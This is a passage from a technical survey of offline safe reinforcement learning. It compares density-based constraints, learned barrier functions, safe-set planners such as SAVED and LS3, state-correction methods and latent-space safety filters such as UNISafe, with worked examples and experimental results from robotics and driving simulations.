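The output is 0.96 for p = 0.1 and 0.67 for p = 0.01, but 0 when no recorded action works. MoViL converts the output back to an estimate of p, corrects it on held-out data and keeps states where the estimate is at least p_min, usually 0.1. A viable state deleted by mistake is never restored, and its deletion can cause others, so MoViL always keeps a recorded state if the next k recorded steps were safe.

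Wang and Zhang prove that the learned sets are reliable under strict conditions. Suppose that in every state of some set C, the recorded behaviour makes a safe transition within C with probability at least α. Suppose also that the estimates of p are never more than ε₋ too low or ε₊ too high. If the dynamics are deterministic and ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋, the set at layer k contains all of C and no state from which k safe steps are impossible. With α = 0.2 and ε₋ = ε₊ = 0.05, p_min = 0.1 satisfies the inequality. But the error bounds must hold at every state in the previous layer's set, including those far from any recording, and training a network does not guarantee this.

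Wang and Zhang tested the sets on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and must steer around a round obstacle. They trained on 200,000 transitions and compared the result with a numerical HJ solution. The overlap between the two sets was 99.3% of their union. The figure was 99.1% for a method that uses the car's known dynamics, and 94.5% for FISOR, an earlier method that learns a discounted safety value from recordings. MoViL trained in 46 seconds, while the method with known dynamics took about 50 minutes.

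MoViL made the more dangerous kind of error, accepting 0.42% of the states from which a collision was unavoidable. FISOR accepted none of these but rejected 5.5% of the safe states. The discounting used by Fisac and colleagues would by itself make a method accept too many states, so FISOR probably rejects safe states for another reason, such as how it approximates the best action.

MoViL was also tested on 17 driving and robot tasks, with three training runs per task and 20 test episodes per run. A policy imitated the highest-reward recordings among those with low safety costs, and a separate pair of classifiers checked its actions. MoViL stayed within the cost limit on every task, with an average cost of 4% of the limit on the eight robot tasks and 3% on the nine driving tasks. Much of this result came from the imitation policy. On the robot tasks, it stayed just within the limit on average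 even without the check, and it earned more reward.

MoViL constrains a labelled hazard, such as a collision, and its only requirement on data coverage is p_min: the recorded actions that lead to the previous set must together make up at least a tenth of the behaviour in a state. The state itself may be very rare. Wang and Zhang also assume that the next state alone determines whether a transition is a violation, so a designer who wanted to enforce a density threshold would have to run the recursion on state-action pairs. The classifiers that check actions learn only from recorded actions, so they can also be wrong about unfamiliar ones. MoViL uses the lower of the two scores but has no conservative term.

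### Lowering a barrier function where untried actions lead

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, add a conservative term to a barrier function. They train a network B from recordings in which every state used for training carries a label, safe or unsafe. Five terms of the loss come from the labels and the barrier condition:

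- two terms make B positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones;
- two terms make the barrier condition hold on recorded transitions to safe states and fail on transitions to unsafe ones;
- one term penalizes large changes in B between consecutive states.

The sixth term handles unfamiliar states. From each safe state x, a learned dynamics model predicts the next state x'_v for a set of randomly chosen actions v, and the loss includes the average over safe states of

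τ ln Σ_v exp(B(x'_v)/τ).

This is a soft version of the maximum, which approaches the true maximum as τ goes to 0. Reducing this soft maximum lowers B most where B is highest. For three predicted states with B = −1, 0 and 3 and τ = 1, the state with B = 3 gets 94% of the downward push. The LDM's printed formula lacks this stronger correction of the most optimistic values. The other terms keep B high at familiar safe states. The weak point is the dynamics model, which has to predict the results of actions that may not appear in the recorded data.

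Tabbara and Sibai used each learned barrier function as a filter to correct the actions of several controllers. In one task, the agent had to steer around an obstacle using overhead images. Across three controllers with 50 runs each, the collision rate averaged 1.3% with the full loss and 14.0% without its sixth, conservative term. Including that term also raised the share of runs that reached the goal from 60% to 79%. In a version of the task where the filter was given the agent's position, there were no collisions with either loss, so the conservative term brought no measurable benefit.

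They also tested an earlier method, the in-distribution barrier function of Castañeda and colleagues. It fits a model of P(a | s), samples random actions and labels the next state as OOD if the action's density is below a threshold. On the image task, the collision rate averaged 34.7%. When the filter was given the position, only 6% of runs reached the goal, because the states labelled OOD overlapped with states on other recorded trajectories. A low-density action can still lead to an in-distribution state, so the action's density is a poor basis for labelling the next state OOD.

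On two simulated robots with speed limits, the conservative filter reduced the average safety cost of five controllers from 1.49 to 0.59 on one robot and from 0.74 to 0.31 on the other. The cost limit was 1, and one of the five controllers still exceeded it on both robots. Average reward fell slightly.

The method constrains a labelled hazard and discourages unfamiliar states without setting a density threshold. The experiments measured collisions, speeding and task success, which are only indirect evidence that the agent stayed near its data. Tabbara and Sibai give no formal guarantee.

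### Treating unfamiliar regions as failures

Another approach uses an ordinary reward and treats leaving the familiar region as a failure. MOReL (Kidambi, Rajeswaran et al., 2020) fits an ensemble of dynamics models and marks a state-action pair as unknown if the models' predictions for it disagree too much. It then builds a modified model in which every unknown pair leads to an absorbing state, which has a large negative reward and which the agent cannot leave. A standard planning or reinforcement learning algorithm can learn the task in this modified model.

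Like the penalties that Massiani and colleagues studied, this one must outweigh the task's rewards even after discounting. Suppose the state-action pairs at state 3 in the two-branch example are unknown and the agent receives a single penalty p on reaching them. At γ = 0.9, the return is 2.71 before the penalty for going right and −2.71 for going left, so the agent goes left only if 0.729p exceeds 5.42, or p > 7.4. If the branches are 117 steps long and γ = 0.99, p must exceed about 448. The designer therefore has to know roughly how far away the traps are. MOReL constrains model disagreement rather than density, and the policy it learns is specific to one task.

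Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, separate the safety filter from the task and let the familiar region grow. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, starts with some recordings and a definition of failure, then repeats a cycle:

1. It fits an ensemble of dynamics models to all the data so far. A pair counts as certain if the uncertainty due to disagreement among the models is below a threshold.
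2. It trains a filter entirely inside the learned model. The filter draws a flat boundary through the space of actions and moves any action on the forbidden side to the nearest permitted one.
3. It trains a task policy with the filter switched on, collects new data in the real environment and adds this to the recordings.

The filter earns a reward of 1 for every step in which the state is safe and the pair is certain. Otherwise it receives −1/(1 − γ) and the simulated run ends. If the filter first fails after n successful steps, its total discounted reward is

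(1 − 2γⁿ) / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, this is −100 for immediate failure, −81 for failure after 10 steps, about 0 for failure after 69 steps, and 100 if failure never comes. The value therefore measures how long the filter can postpone failure. A filter that forbids almost everything might also score well, so the training objective includes a penalty on restrictive boundaries.

Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with three other learning algorithms on two simulated systems, using ten random seeds. One system was a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal at the edge of its track, and the other was a walking robot with 17 state and 6 action dimensions. Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than any of the others, and at most one failure per seed on the cart. It earned more reward than the other safe learning methods on the cart and about as much as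 the best of them on the walker, but an algorithm without safety measures earned more on both.

On the cart, the initial recordings lay far from the goal, so the certain region had to expand a long way before the agent could reach the goal. An LDM trained once on those recordings would have kept the agent away from it. Expansion worked less well on the walker, where reward stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues list expansion in high-dimensional spaces as a limitation. The filter constrains labelled failures and model uncertainty together, without a density threshold, so its protection depends on the learned model's accuracy wherever the ensemble agrees.

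## Constraining a controller at run time

Kang and colleagues use the trained G to screen the plans of a model-predictive controller, which then maximizes its reward only over the plans that pass.

### Planning under the constraint

At each time step, the planner looks for the sequence of H actions that maximizes

r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H)

subject to

G(s_t, a_t) ≤ −log c for every t from 1 to H.

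Here s₁ is the observed state, and the learned dynamics model predicts the later ones. Kang and colleagues approximate the solution by random search:

1. Sample many candidate action sequences.
2. Use the dynamics model to predict the states that each sequence passes through.
3. Discard every sequence with a state-action pair whose G exceeds −log c.
4. Among the remaining sequences, find the one with the highest total reward, execute its first action, observe the new state and start again.
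5. If no sequence remains, execute the action of the fallback policy π, the network that learned to output low-G actions while G was being trained.

An example is the one-dimensional system x' = 1.1x + a with random recordings. Its dense actions have |a| ≤ 0.1, and the agent can stay in dense data if it starts with |x| ≤ 1. G(x, a) is the larger of E₀ + 50a² and E₀ + x'²/2, and the limit on G is E₀ + 0.5. Suppose the agent is at x = 0.95, its reward is the next state x', and it samples four actions.

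| Action | Next state | E − E₀ | G − E₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.09 | 0.955 | 0.405 | 0.456 |
| −0.06 | 0.985 | 0.180 | 0.485 |
| −0.02 | 1.025 | 0.020 | 0.525 |
| +0.05 | 1.095 | 0.125 | 0.600 |

All four actions pass the density check, so a planner that checks only E picks +0.05 for its higher reward. From 1.095, the agent can no longer stay in regions of dense data. The constraint on G rules out the last two actions, so a planner that uses it picks −0.06.

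If G is exact, the condition on the first action is enough to keep the density at or above c. This condition uses the observed state, so errors in the dynamics model cannot affect it. The conditions on later steps stop the planner from choosing a first action to pursue rewards that it could collect only by leaving the certified set. They also discourage plans that rely on the dynamics model where it has little data, but they use predicted states, so they depend on the model's accuracy.

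### When no sampled plan passes

An agent in the certified set has a permitted action at every step, but a random search may miss it. At x = 0.95, the permitted actions run from −0.1 to −0.045. A sample drawn evenly from −1 to 1 falls in this range with probability 2.75%, so 1,024 samples almost certainly include a permitted action. If a robot has three joints and each joint's action has to fall in a range this narrow, the probability per sample drops to 0.0275³, about 1 in 48,000, and 1,024 samples include a permitted action about 2% of the time. Kang and colleagues drew the hopping robot's candidates from a normal distribution fitted to the recorded actions, which should improve these odds.

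The fallback policy needs no search. In the example, the action with the lowest G is −0.095, which holds the state at 0.95. But the policy does not depend on the task, so an agent that often uses it will make little progress.

The search also finds nothing when the agent is outside the certified set because of a disturbance, an error in G or an unusual starting state. Even an exact G may then fail to lead the agent back. Suppose two actions both have E = 6.68 in the current state. One leads straight to dense data, while the other leaves the agent where it is. The lowest density on either path is the current one, so G is 6.68 for both actions, and minimizing G does not favor the first. A learned G is also least reliable in such states, because training corrected it only at recorded pairs.

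### Why a constraint instead of a penalty

The constraint on G holds whatever the task's reward is. If the reward function instead included a penalty for leaving the data distribution, a large enough task reward could outweigh it.

In the two-branch example at c = 1/8, going right exceeds the limit on G by 4.61. The agent's first step earns a reward of 1 if it goes right and −1 if it goes left. A one-step planner that subtracts λ times the excess from the reward goes left only when 1 − 4.61λ < −1, or λ > 0.43. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 100, λ has to exceed 43. Under the constraint G ≤ 2.08, the agent goes left in both cases.

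Thananjeyan and colleagues had to set such a penalty for the model-free algorithms in their experiments, which learn a policy without planning. These algorithms received a reward of −1 for every step outside the goal and −100 for breaking a constraint. The researchers also varied the constraint penalty on a task with an obstacle. A high penalty made the agent avoid the obstacle but take much longer to learn the task, while a low one made it take more risks and succeed more often.

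### The hopper, lander and glucose experiments

Kang and colleagues tested the constraint in three simulations. A one-legged robot had to hop to a target position, a spacecraft had to land on a pad, and an insulin controller had to keep a patient's blood glucose near 140.

| Task | State and action dimensions | Recorded transitions | Candidates per step | Test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12 and 3 | 8,499,511 | 1,024 | 10 for each of five targets |
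| Lunar lander | 8 and 2 | 1,650,022 | 8,000 | 10 for each of two pads |
| Blood glucose | 2 and 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,024 | 100 |

The hopper and lander recordings came from expert policies heading for many different targets, with random noise added to their actions for wider coverage. Copying the recorded actions would therefore not take the agent to a particular target. The glucose recordings came from a conventional feedback controller.

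Four versions of the planner used a dynamics model trained on the same recordings. One constrained G, one constrained the density, one constrained the variance of five dynamics models' predictions, and one had no constraint. The density and variance versions also had fallback policies, which Kang and colleagues trained to choose the action with the best constraint value at the current step.

Kang and colleagues chart the median rewards over five random seeds. They compare the methods at each one's best threshold and by the sum of rewards over a range of thresholds, which indicates how much a poor threshold lowers the reward. The unconstrained planner rarely completed a task. The density and variance constraints both improved on it, and the LDM constraint performed best on every task. The error bars run from the 25th to the 75th percentile. With five seeds, these are roughly the second-lowest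 and second-highest results, so the bars don't show the worst result.

Kang and colleagues tested the constraint on the hopper at a range of thresholds, each expressed as the percentage of recorded pairs that fail it. At 0, the hopper fell over, much as it did without a constraint. At 50, it hopped to the target. At 100, it stood still, which kept it in familiar states but did not complete the task. Since a threshold of 100 rejects essentially all recorded pairs, few sampled actions can have passed, and the fallback policy probably controlled the hopper for most of that run.

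### Weak points in the comparison

Kang and colleagues counted failures, such as the hopper falling or the patient's glucose becoming dangerously high or low, rather than how often the agent left D_c, because they considered it unclear how to judge objectively whether a trajectory is in-distribution. Their recordings consist mostly of non-failing states, so a failure usually means the agent has left the data. But a hopper can also move in a way no expert did without falling, and the failure rate does not include such cases. Scoring each test trajectory with the density model would have been a more direct measure, although the scores would have included that model's errors.

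The planner used a horizon of only one step (H = 1) in all three tasks. At that horizon, the density constraint is a greedy check, which is the version most likely to fail. The experiments don't show how well the density constraint would have done with a more typical horizon of 10 or 20 steps. With such a short horizon, nearly all the foresight also had to come from G. An objective that rewards only being closer to the target after one step does not reward the hopper for keeping its balance. The successful hopping is therefore probably due in large part to G, which kept the robot close to the experts' gait.

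Kang and colleagues also gave the LDM information about failure by assigning very low densities to the points where hopper and lander episodes ended early. The backups spread these low densities to the steps that led to each failure, so G learned to predict falls and crashes as well as unfamiliar states, which helps on a test that counts failures. The density version seems not to have had this help, because the paper describes the labels as part of preparing the data for LDM training and lists the unmodified density model as the density version's constraint. The labels cannot explain the LDM's whole advantage, since it also performed best on the glucose data, which had no hand-made labels.

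The appendix also mentions a fourth task, with a ventilator, but gives no results for it. The evidence for the LDM as a run-time constraint thus comes from three simulated tasks, and the clearest comparison is on the smallest.

### Ending each plan among earlier successes

SAVED, the algorithm by Thananjeyan and colleagues, uses the states from earlier successful runs as a set where the agent can remain, so it does not need a value function like G to find one. The agent has already reached the goal from each of these states, so each has a safe continuation. If the dynamics are deterministic and the agent can stay at the goal, the set is control-invariant, because each recorded state leads to the next one and finally to the goal.

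The planner may pass through unvisited states as long as the plan ends near a previously visited one, so the agent can find shortcuts that no demonstration contains. After each successful run, SAVED adds the visited states to the set, which lets the agent explore further on the next attempt. It can also drop states added long ago, because the current policy may no longer be able to reach the goal from them.

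SAVED suits tasks that an agent repeats from nearly the same starting point to a fixed goal. The user supplies a modest number of demonstrations, which may be slow but must not break any constraint, and a rule that identifies forbidden states. Each step outside the goal has a cost of 1. An ensemble of five networks predicts the dynamics, and a second ensemble estimates the remaining cost from the end of each plan.

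The planner uses the learned model to simulate several runs of each candidate sequence. It discards a sequence if any run ends outside the region around earlier successful states, or if the fraction of runs that break a constraint exceeds 1 − β. With β = 0.8, up to a fifth of the runs may break a constraint.

Unlike the LDM, this constraint ignores actions and applies only to the end of the plan. In the two-branch example, suppose the goal is −3 and the successful runs are the left-hand walks, so the safe states are 0, −1, −2 and −3. A planner that must end in one of them could still go right to 1 and plan to step back to 0. No player took that step, so the plan relies on a prediction that the data does not support. The prediction is right here, but on a real robot it could be wrong and leave the agent stranded outside the safe set.

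Thananjeyan and colleagues first tested SAVED on four simulated navigation tasks, three of which had obstacles restricting the path to the goal. SAVED never broke a constraint and succeeded more often than the other reinforcement learning methods that received the same sparse cost. Its results after 100 training runs were comparable to those of the model-free methods after 10,000. Without the requirement to end near earlier successes, its success rate was much lower, especially around obstacles. The requirement made no difference on a simple reaching task with a simulated robot arm, but it made learning more stable when the arm had to pick up a block.

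SAVED was also trained directly on a surgical robot that ties knots. It controlled the part of one arm's motion that wraps the thread, and the arm had to stay within 1 cm of the demonstrated path. Training started from 100 demonstrations that averaged about 34 steps each. During 50 training runs, which lasted about an hour, more than 75% of attempts succeeded, compared with less than 5% for the other methods. The trained controller then tied the knot in all 20 trials, taking 21.9 steps on average and never more than 25. However, 20 successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence.

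The distance α that SAVED allows between a safe state and the nearest earlier success has a similar effect to the LDM threshold. When α was too small on a task with an obstacle, the agent could barely explore and often failed to find plans that led towards the goal. When α was too large, it entered unsafe regions early in training. The number of demonstrations mattered less. The agent completed the task consistently with 20 and sometimes with only 10.

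In earlier work behind this approach, Rosolia and Borrelli assumed known dynamics and certain regularity conditions, and proved that a planner whose plans always end in the set of earlier successes never runs out of permitted plans and improves from one run to the next. These proofs don't apply to SAVED, because it learns its dynamics and expands the recorded points into a continuous region. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave safety guarantees for SAVED to future work.

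### Replacing the density with a classifier

Distances between recorded states are less useful when the agent observes camera images. Each query also takes longer as more states are stored. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) keeps the requirement that plans end in a safe set but represents the set with a neural network. It compresses each image into 32 numbers, called a latent state, and trains a classifier f on the latent states to distinguish states in successful runs from other recorded states.

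A run that starts well may fail later because of one bad action, and plain labels would then count its early states as unsafe. The training target for a recorded state s with next state s' is therefore

max{ 1 if s appears in a successful run and 0 otherwise, γ f(s') }.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a failed run passes through a state that the classifier rates at 1. The target is then 0.9 for the state one step earlier and 0.73 for the state three steps earlier. Like the LDM backup, this target is the maximum of the current step's value and a discounted future value. But the LS3 target spreads evidence of safety backwards, since a high f marks a safe state, whereas the LDM backup spreads evidence of danger, since a high G marks a dangerous one.

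The LS3 planner requires the predicted final latent state to score above a threshold that it adjusts during execution. A separate classifier estimates the probability of violating a constraint at the preceding steps. In three simulated tasks and a cable-routing task on a physical robot, Wilcox and colleagues found that LS3 learned more efficiently than earlier algorithms while satisfying the constraints.

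A classifier can represent complicated sets, but it does not measure how similar a state is to earlier data. The top-hat kernel in SAVED gives a density of zero to any state far from all earlier successes. The LS3 classifier learns only to separate successes from failures in the recordings, so it may give a high score to a latent state unlike any of them. A planner that searches many candidate sequences could find such a state. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that continuous approximations of safe sets lose the theoretical guarantees of the original method.

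### Returning from outside the data

All these planners try to keep the agent from leaving the data, but an agent can start outside it. In a standard benchmark, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah starts each episode in a random state with 17 coordinates, each between −0.1 and 0.1. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022) point out in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a data set of a million transitions contains only about 1,000 such starting states, so the robot will very probably start from one that is not in the data. Random disturbances can also push an agent out of the data later.

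Methods that restrict only the choice of action offer little help in this situation. An agent that repeats the usual action from an unusual state can drift further away at every step. State deviation correction (SDC) instead trains the policy to return:

1. Take a recorded state s and add a small amount of random noise to get a perturbed state ŝ.
2. Let the policy choose an action at ŝ, and use a learned dynamics model to predict the next state.
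3. From the original s, use a second network to predict a next state that would be typical of the recordings.
4. Adjust the policy to bring the first prediction closer to the second.

SDC generates four samples of each predicted state and compares the two sets using the maximum mean discrepancy. This measure adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets, so it is zero when the sets coincide. The policy maximizes a value function trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL), subject to a limit of 0.05 on the average discrepancy.

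In the one-dimensional system with stabilising recordings, the typical action is −0.5x, so at 5 the agent typically takes the action −2.5 and moves to 3. If noise shifts the state to 5.2, SDC trains the policy to still reach 3, which takes an action of −2.72. Repeating the recorded action of −2.5 would lead to 3.22.

Zhang and colleagues predict only one step at a time because the dynamics model is more accurate over short distances. They report that SDC is competitive with the best methods on standard benchmarks and that, when the data contains few expert samples, it performs far better than methods that constrain only actions.

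Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare SDC's benchmark scores with those of CQL alone, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. On recordings from a half-trained hopper policy, the score was 91.3 with SDC and 58.0 without it. For HalfCheetah with a mixture of half-trained and expert recordings, the scores were 101.3 and 62.4. SDC made almost no difference for the hopper with random recordings (10.6 and 10.8) or with recordings collected over the course of training (48.2 and 48.6). These scores measure reward, so they don't directly show how often the agent returned to states in its data.

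Jiang and colleagues also argue that returning mechanically to the data is too conservative, since another action might earn more reward from the perturbed state. Their method, C-CQL, uses an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that leads from one state to another. They perturb the first state of a recorded transition, keep its next state, and use the model to predict the connecting action. Training then raises the estimated value of this action and lowers the values of the current policy's actions. On the hopper recordings collected during training, C-CQL scored 101.2 against 48.2 for SDC. On the mixed HalfCheetah data, C-CQL scored 99.1, slightly lower than SDC.

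Jiang and colleagues present C-CQL as a generalisation of both CQL and a version of SDC that also rewards the next step. Their argument assumes that the recorded behaviour can lead from any state to any other in one step with positive probability. Deterministic dynamics usually violate this assumption, so the benchmark scores support the method better than the theory does.

*Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that guides the agent from low-density states towards high-density regions, rather than towards the recorded successor of a nearby state.

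None of this guarantees that the agent can stay in the data once it has returned. SDC aims for the state that usually came next in the recordings, even if the recorded behaviour was leaving the dense region. In the two-branch example, the recorded successor of state 2 is always 3, so an agent perturbed near 2 would learn to return to the sparse end. In the one-dimensional system with random recordings, the typical successor of x is 1.1x, so an agent that starts near 5 and keeps returning to typical successors passes 10, the edge of the recorded states, after eight steps. The value function might steer the policy away from such a path, but only if the task reward favours staying. Aiming for high density has the same weakness, because a dense state may lead only to sparse ones.

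The training condition is also weaker than an invariance condition. SDC limits the average discrepancy over small random perturbations, so the policy may fail to return from some of them, and it isn't trained on larger ones. The dynamics model has to predict what happens at the perturbed states, some of which are outside its training data by design.

A designer could combine the two approaches by training the policy to return to states in the certified set of an LDM. Once there, the agent could stay in the set, if G was accurate there. On the way back, it would still pass through states that the data does not cover, where neither the dynamics model nor G is reliable.

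## Working from images and learned latent states

Most of the controllers described so far receive their state as a short list of physical quantities, but a robot that relies on cameras receives images. A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 numbers, and a density model fitted to images can assign higher likelihood to images unlike its training data than to images that resemble it. A single image also omits much of what determines the next one, such as how fast an object is moving.

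### How a world model's errors reach the safety function

Engineers deal with this by training a world model. Its encoder compresses the current image, usually together with the previous latent state or the robot's own sensor readings, into a latent state z. Its dynamics model predicts the next latent state from z and an action a. The designer can then compute a value function or barrier function on z, using predicted transitions in place of the unknown f.

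Both networks can cause errors in the safety function. Suppose a ball is rolling towards a block, and the encoder keeps the ball's position but drops its speed. Braking now would stop a slow ball in time but not a fast one. Both situations produce the same z, so any filter that takes only z and a as input gives the same answer for both, and is wrong about one of them. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) that a second encoder can recover the speed, provided the observations contain it.

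They also estimate how many safe transitions a filter must reject because of such mixing. They group recorded transitions with similar latent states and actions into cells, and define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 150 of 1,000 safe transitions lie in such cells, the overlap is 15%, and a filter that makes one decision per cell must reject at least those 150 to reject every recorded unsafe transition. A trained classifier can separate transitions within a cell, but not transitions with exactly the same latent state z and action a. In a visual navigation task, the overlap was lowest when the researchers trained a separate encoder on safety labels alone, and the filter built on that encoder rejected the fewest safe actions.

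Errors in the dynamics model can hide danger. Seo and colleagues trained a world model on recordings of a simulated car that never entered one part of the map. When the model predicted a drive into that part, the predicted car jumped to a safe position elsewhere. A value function computed from such predictions rates the drive as safe. Model errors can also make safe states look unsafe. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) used recordings in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter marked states as unsafe if avoiding a collision there required a right turn.

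A density threshold is also harder to use in latent space. An encoder is a nonlinear change of coordinates, so the density of a latent state depends on how training stretched the space as well as how much data lies there.

### In-distribution barrier functions

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, learn a barrier function B on latent states from recordings of safe behaviour alone. They want B to be positive at states that resemble the recordings and negative elsewhere. Their latent dynamics run in continuous time and have the form

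dz/dt = f(z) + g(z)a,

where f and g are networks. For any given z, the effect of the action is linear, which makes the filter fast to compute.

The training loss has three parts. Write [v]⁺ for the larger of v and 0, and let m be a small positive margin.

- At recorded states, [m − B(z)]⁺ pushes B up to at least m.
- At negative examples, [m + B(z)]⁺ pushes B down to −m or below.
- At recorded state-action pairs, [m − (∇B(z) · (f(z) + g(z)a) + κB(z))]⁺ pushes B towards the barrier condition. The first product is the rate at which B changes, so B may fall, but no faster than κ times its current value.

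The recordings contain no unsafe states, so Castañeda and colleagues generate the negative examples:

1. They fit a model of the action density P(a | s).
2. At each recorded state, they draw random actions and keep those whose density is below a threshold.
3. They use the dynamics model to roll each of these actions forward by one step, and treat the predicted state as a negative example.

A single step keeps the negative examples close to the data, which helps the network learn where the boundary is.

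The two-branch example shows two weaknesses of this construction. No player ever moved left from state 1, so the action −1 there produces state 0 as a negative example. But every game starts at 0, so one part of the loss pushes B(0) up while another pushes it down. The players also reached state 3 as often as −3, so the first part of the loss pushes B up at both, although the agent can stay in dense data only at −3. Castañeda and colleagues assume that the recordings contain no states from which failure is unavoidable, so predicting which states lead to failure is partly left to whoever collects the data.

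At run time, any controller may propose an action a_ref. The filter replaces it with the action that minimizes

‖a − a_ref‖² subject to ∇B(z) · (f(z) + g(z)a) + κB(z) ≥ 0.

The objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in a, so this is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Running the networks and solving the program took less than 5 milliseconds per step in total. To illustrate the filter, let z be a position on a line, with B(z) = 1 − z, dz/dt = a and κ = 2. At z = 0.8, the constraint is −a + 0.4 ≥ 0, so the filter reduces a proposed speed of 1 to 0.4 but leaves a proposed speed of 0.3 unchanged.

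Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter in two simulations with 64 × 64 images. In the first, a round robot seen from above headed straight for its goal in a room with an obstacle. In the second, a car with a forward-facing camera drove straight ahead in a corridor with four right-angled turns. They compared their filter with one that picks the nearest action whose density P(a | s) exceeds a threshold, and with one that limits the variance of an ensemble's predictions. The table gives the share of time spent in collision (or, for the robot, outside the room) and the total squared change that each filter made to the proposed actions.

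| Filter | Navigation: collision time | Navigation: change | Driving: collision time | Driving: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.28% | 109 | 1.56% | 278 |
| Action density, loosest threshold | 35.6% | 86 | 21.9% | 714 |
| Action density, strictest threshold | 2.48% | 189 | 8.78% | 751 |
| Ensemble variance, best threshold | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

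The barrier function kept collisions and changes to the proposed actions well below those of the strictest density filter, even though the density filter had access to the true state. But the two filters it was compared with are greedy, and they let the proposed action through unchanged if none of 200 random actions passed. The experiment therefore supports looking ahead, but it does not compare the barrier function with a Lyapunov density model or any other method that looks ahead. Collision time is also only a proxy for leaving the data distribution. Both tests were simulations with one fixed layout each, so the low rates may not carry over to other environments.

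Castañeda and colleagues do not claim that their method guarantees invariance. Training encourages the barrier conditions only at individual points, which have zero total volume in the state space. Between these points, the barrier function B may violate the conditions, so solving the quadratic program does not ensure that the system stays in-distribution.

### Reachability inside a world model

An in-distribution barrier function treats any unfamiliar state as unsafe. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy start instead from failures that people can recognise in an image but can't easily describe with equations, such as sweets spilling from a bag. They label recorded images as safe or failed and train a classifier ℓ(z) to be positive for safe latent states and negative for failures.

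The classifier recognises a spill only once it has happened. To find the states from which a spill is unavoidable, the method computes a Hamilton-Jacobi value, the lowest margin that will occur even under the best controller, using the discounted backup of Fisac and colleagues. A reinforcement learning algorithm run inside the world model learns both this value and a safety policy trained to keep it high. In the car simulation, each rollout starts from an encoded recording and lasts only 25 steps, because longer predictions drift away from the data.

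At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If that state's value exceeds a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the robot follows the safety policy for that step.

For a simulated car, an exact solution was available for comparison. From 250 states where the car could avoid a collision, the image-based safety policy avoided a collision in 240, and a policy trained with the true state and dynamics did so in 246. In another simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28. With the filter, the share of runs with a fallen block dropped from 36% to 20%, and the share of successful runs rose from 64% to 80%.

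The same approach worked on a physical arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, 1,000 of them of random actions. A controller trained to grasp the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out.

The filter also prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two of the three kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer and held sweets of different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as bags, but the dynamics model could not predict how they would move. The value function does not penalise unfamiliar predictions, so the filter may rely on them as much as on any others.

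### Counting unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues add this penalty in a filter called UNISafe. They train an ensemble to predict the next latent state and append its disagreement d to z, so the safety function depends on both. A state now counts as a failure if the classifier says so or if d exceeds a threshold ε, which they set by conformal prediction from held-out trajectories. The new margin is

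min{ ℓ(z), b(ε − d) },

where b is a positive scale factor. With ε = b = 1, a state that the classifier rates at a safe 0.8 but that comes from a prediction with disagreement 1.5 gets a margin of −0.5. The same reachability computation as before then finds the states from which the robot can avoid both kinds of failure.

Without the classifier, the margin would be b(ε − d), and the computation would be close to that of a Lyapunov density model, with disagreement in place of E and the sign reversed. UNISafe is therefore the latent-space method closest to the density-based approach, although it measures the model's unreliability instead of the amount of data.

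Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They used 3,000 recordings for training and 1,000 starting positions for testing.

| What counts as failure | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Labelled failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
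| Unfamiliar predictions, world model trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Labelled failures and low density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| Labelled failures and high ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Labelled failures and high disagreement (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Filtering for both kinds of failure roughly halved the failure rate of the unfiltered controller. Replacing UNISafe's measure of disagreement with plain ensemble variance led to slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished, because variance is also high where the outcome is merely random. Filtering for unfamiliarity alone, without labels, was less effective. The world model in that version was also trained on less data, with no failed runs, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the labels.

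Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a physical robot arm playing Jenga, in which a player removes a block from a tower and places it on top. They recorded 720 trajectories, of which 90 ended in failure. The UNISafe filter let a human operator tilt and pull blocks carefully but corrected erratic movements. When the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, it fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter that recognises only labelled failures.

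UNISafe's protection has limits even if training works perfectly. It assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbances occur. Its value function also averages over the world model's possible predictions, so a rare but disastrous outcome may have little effect on the value.

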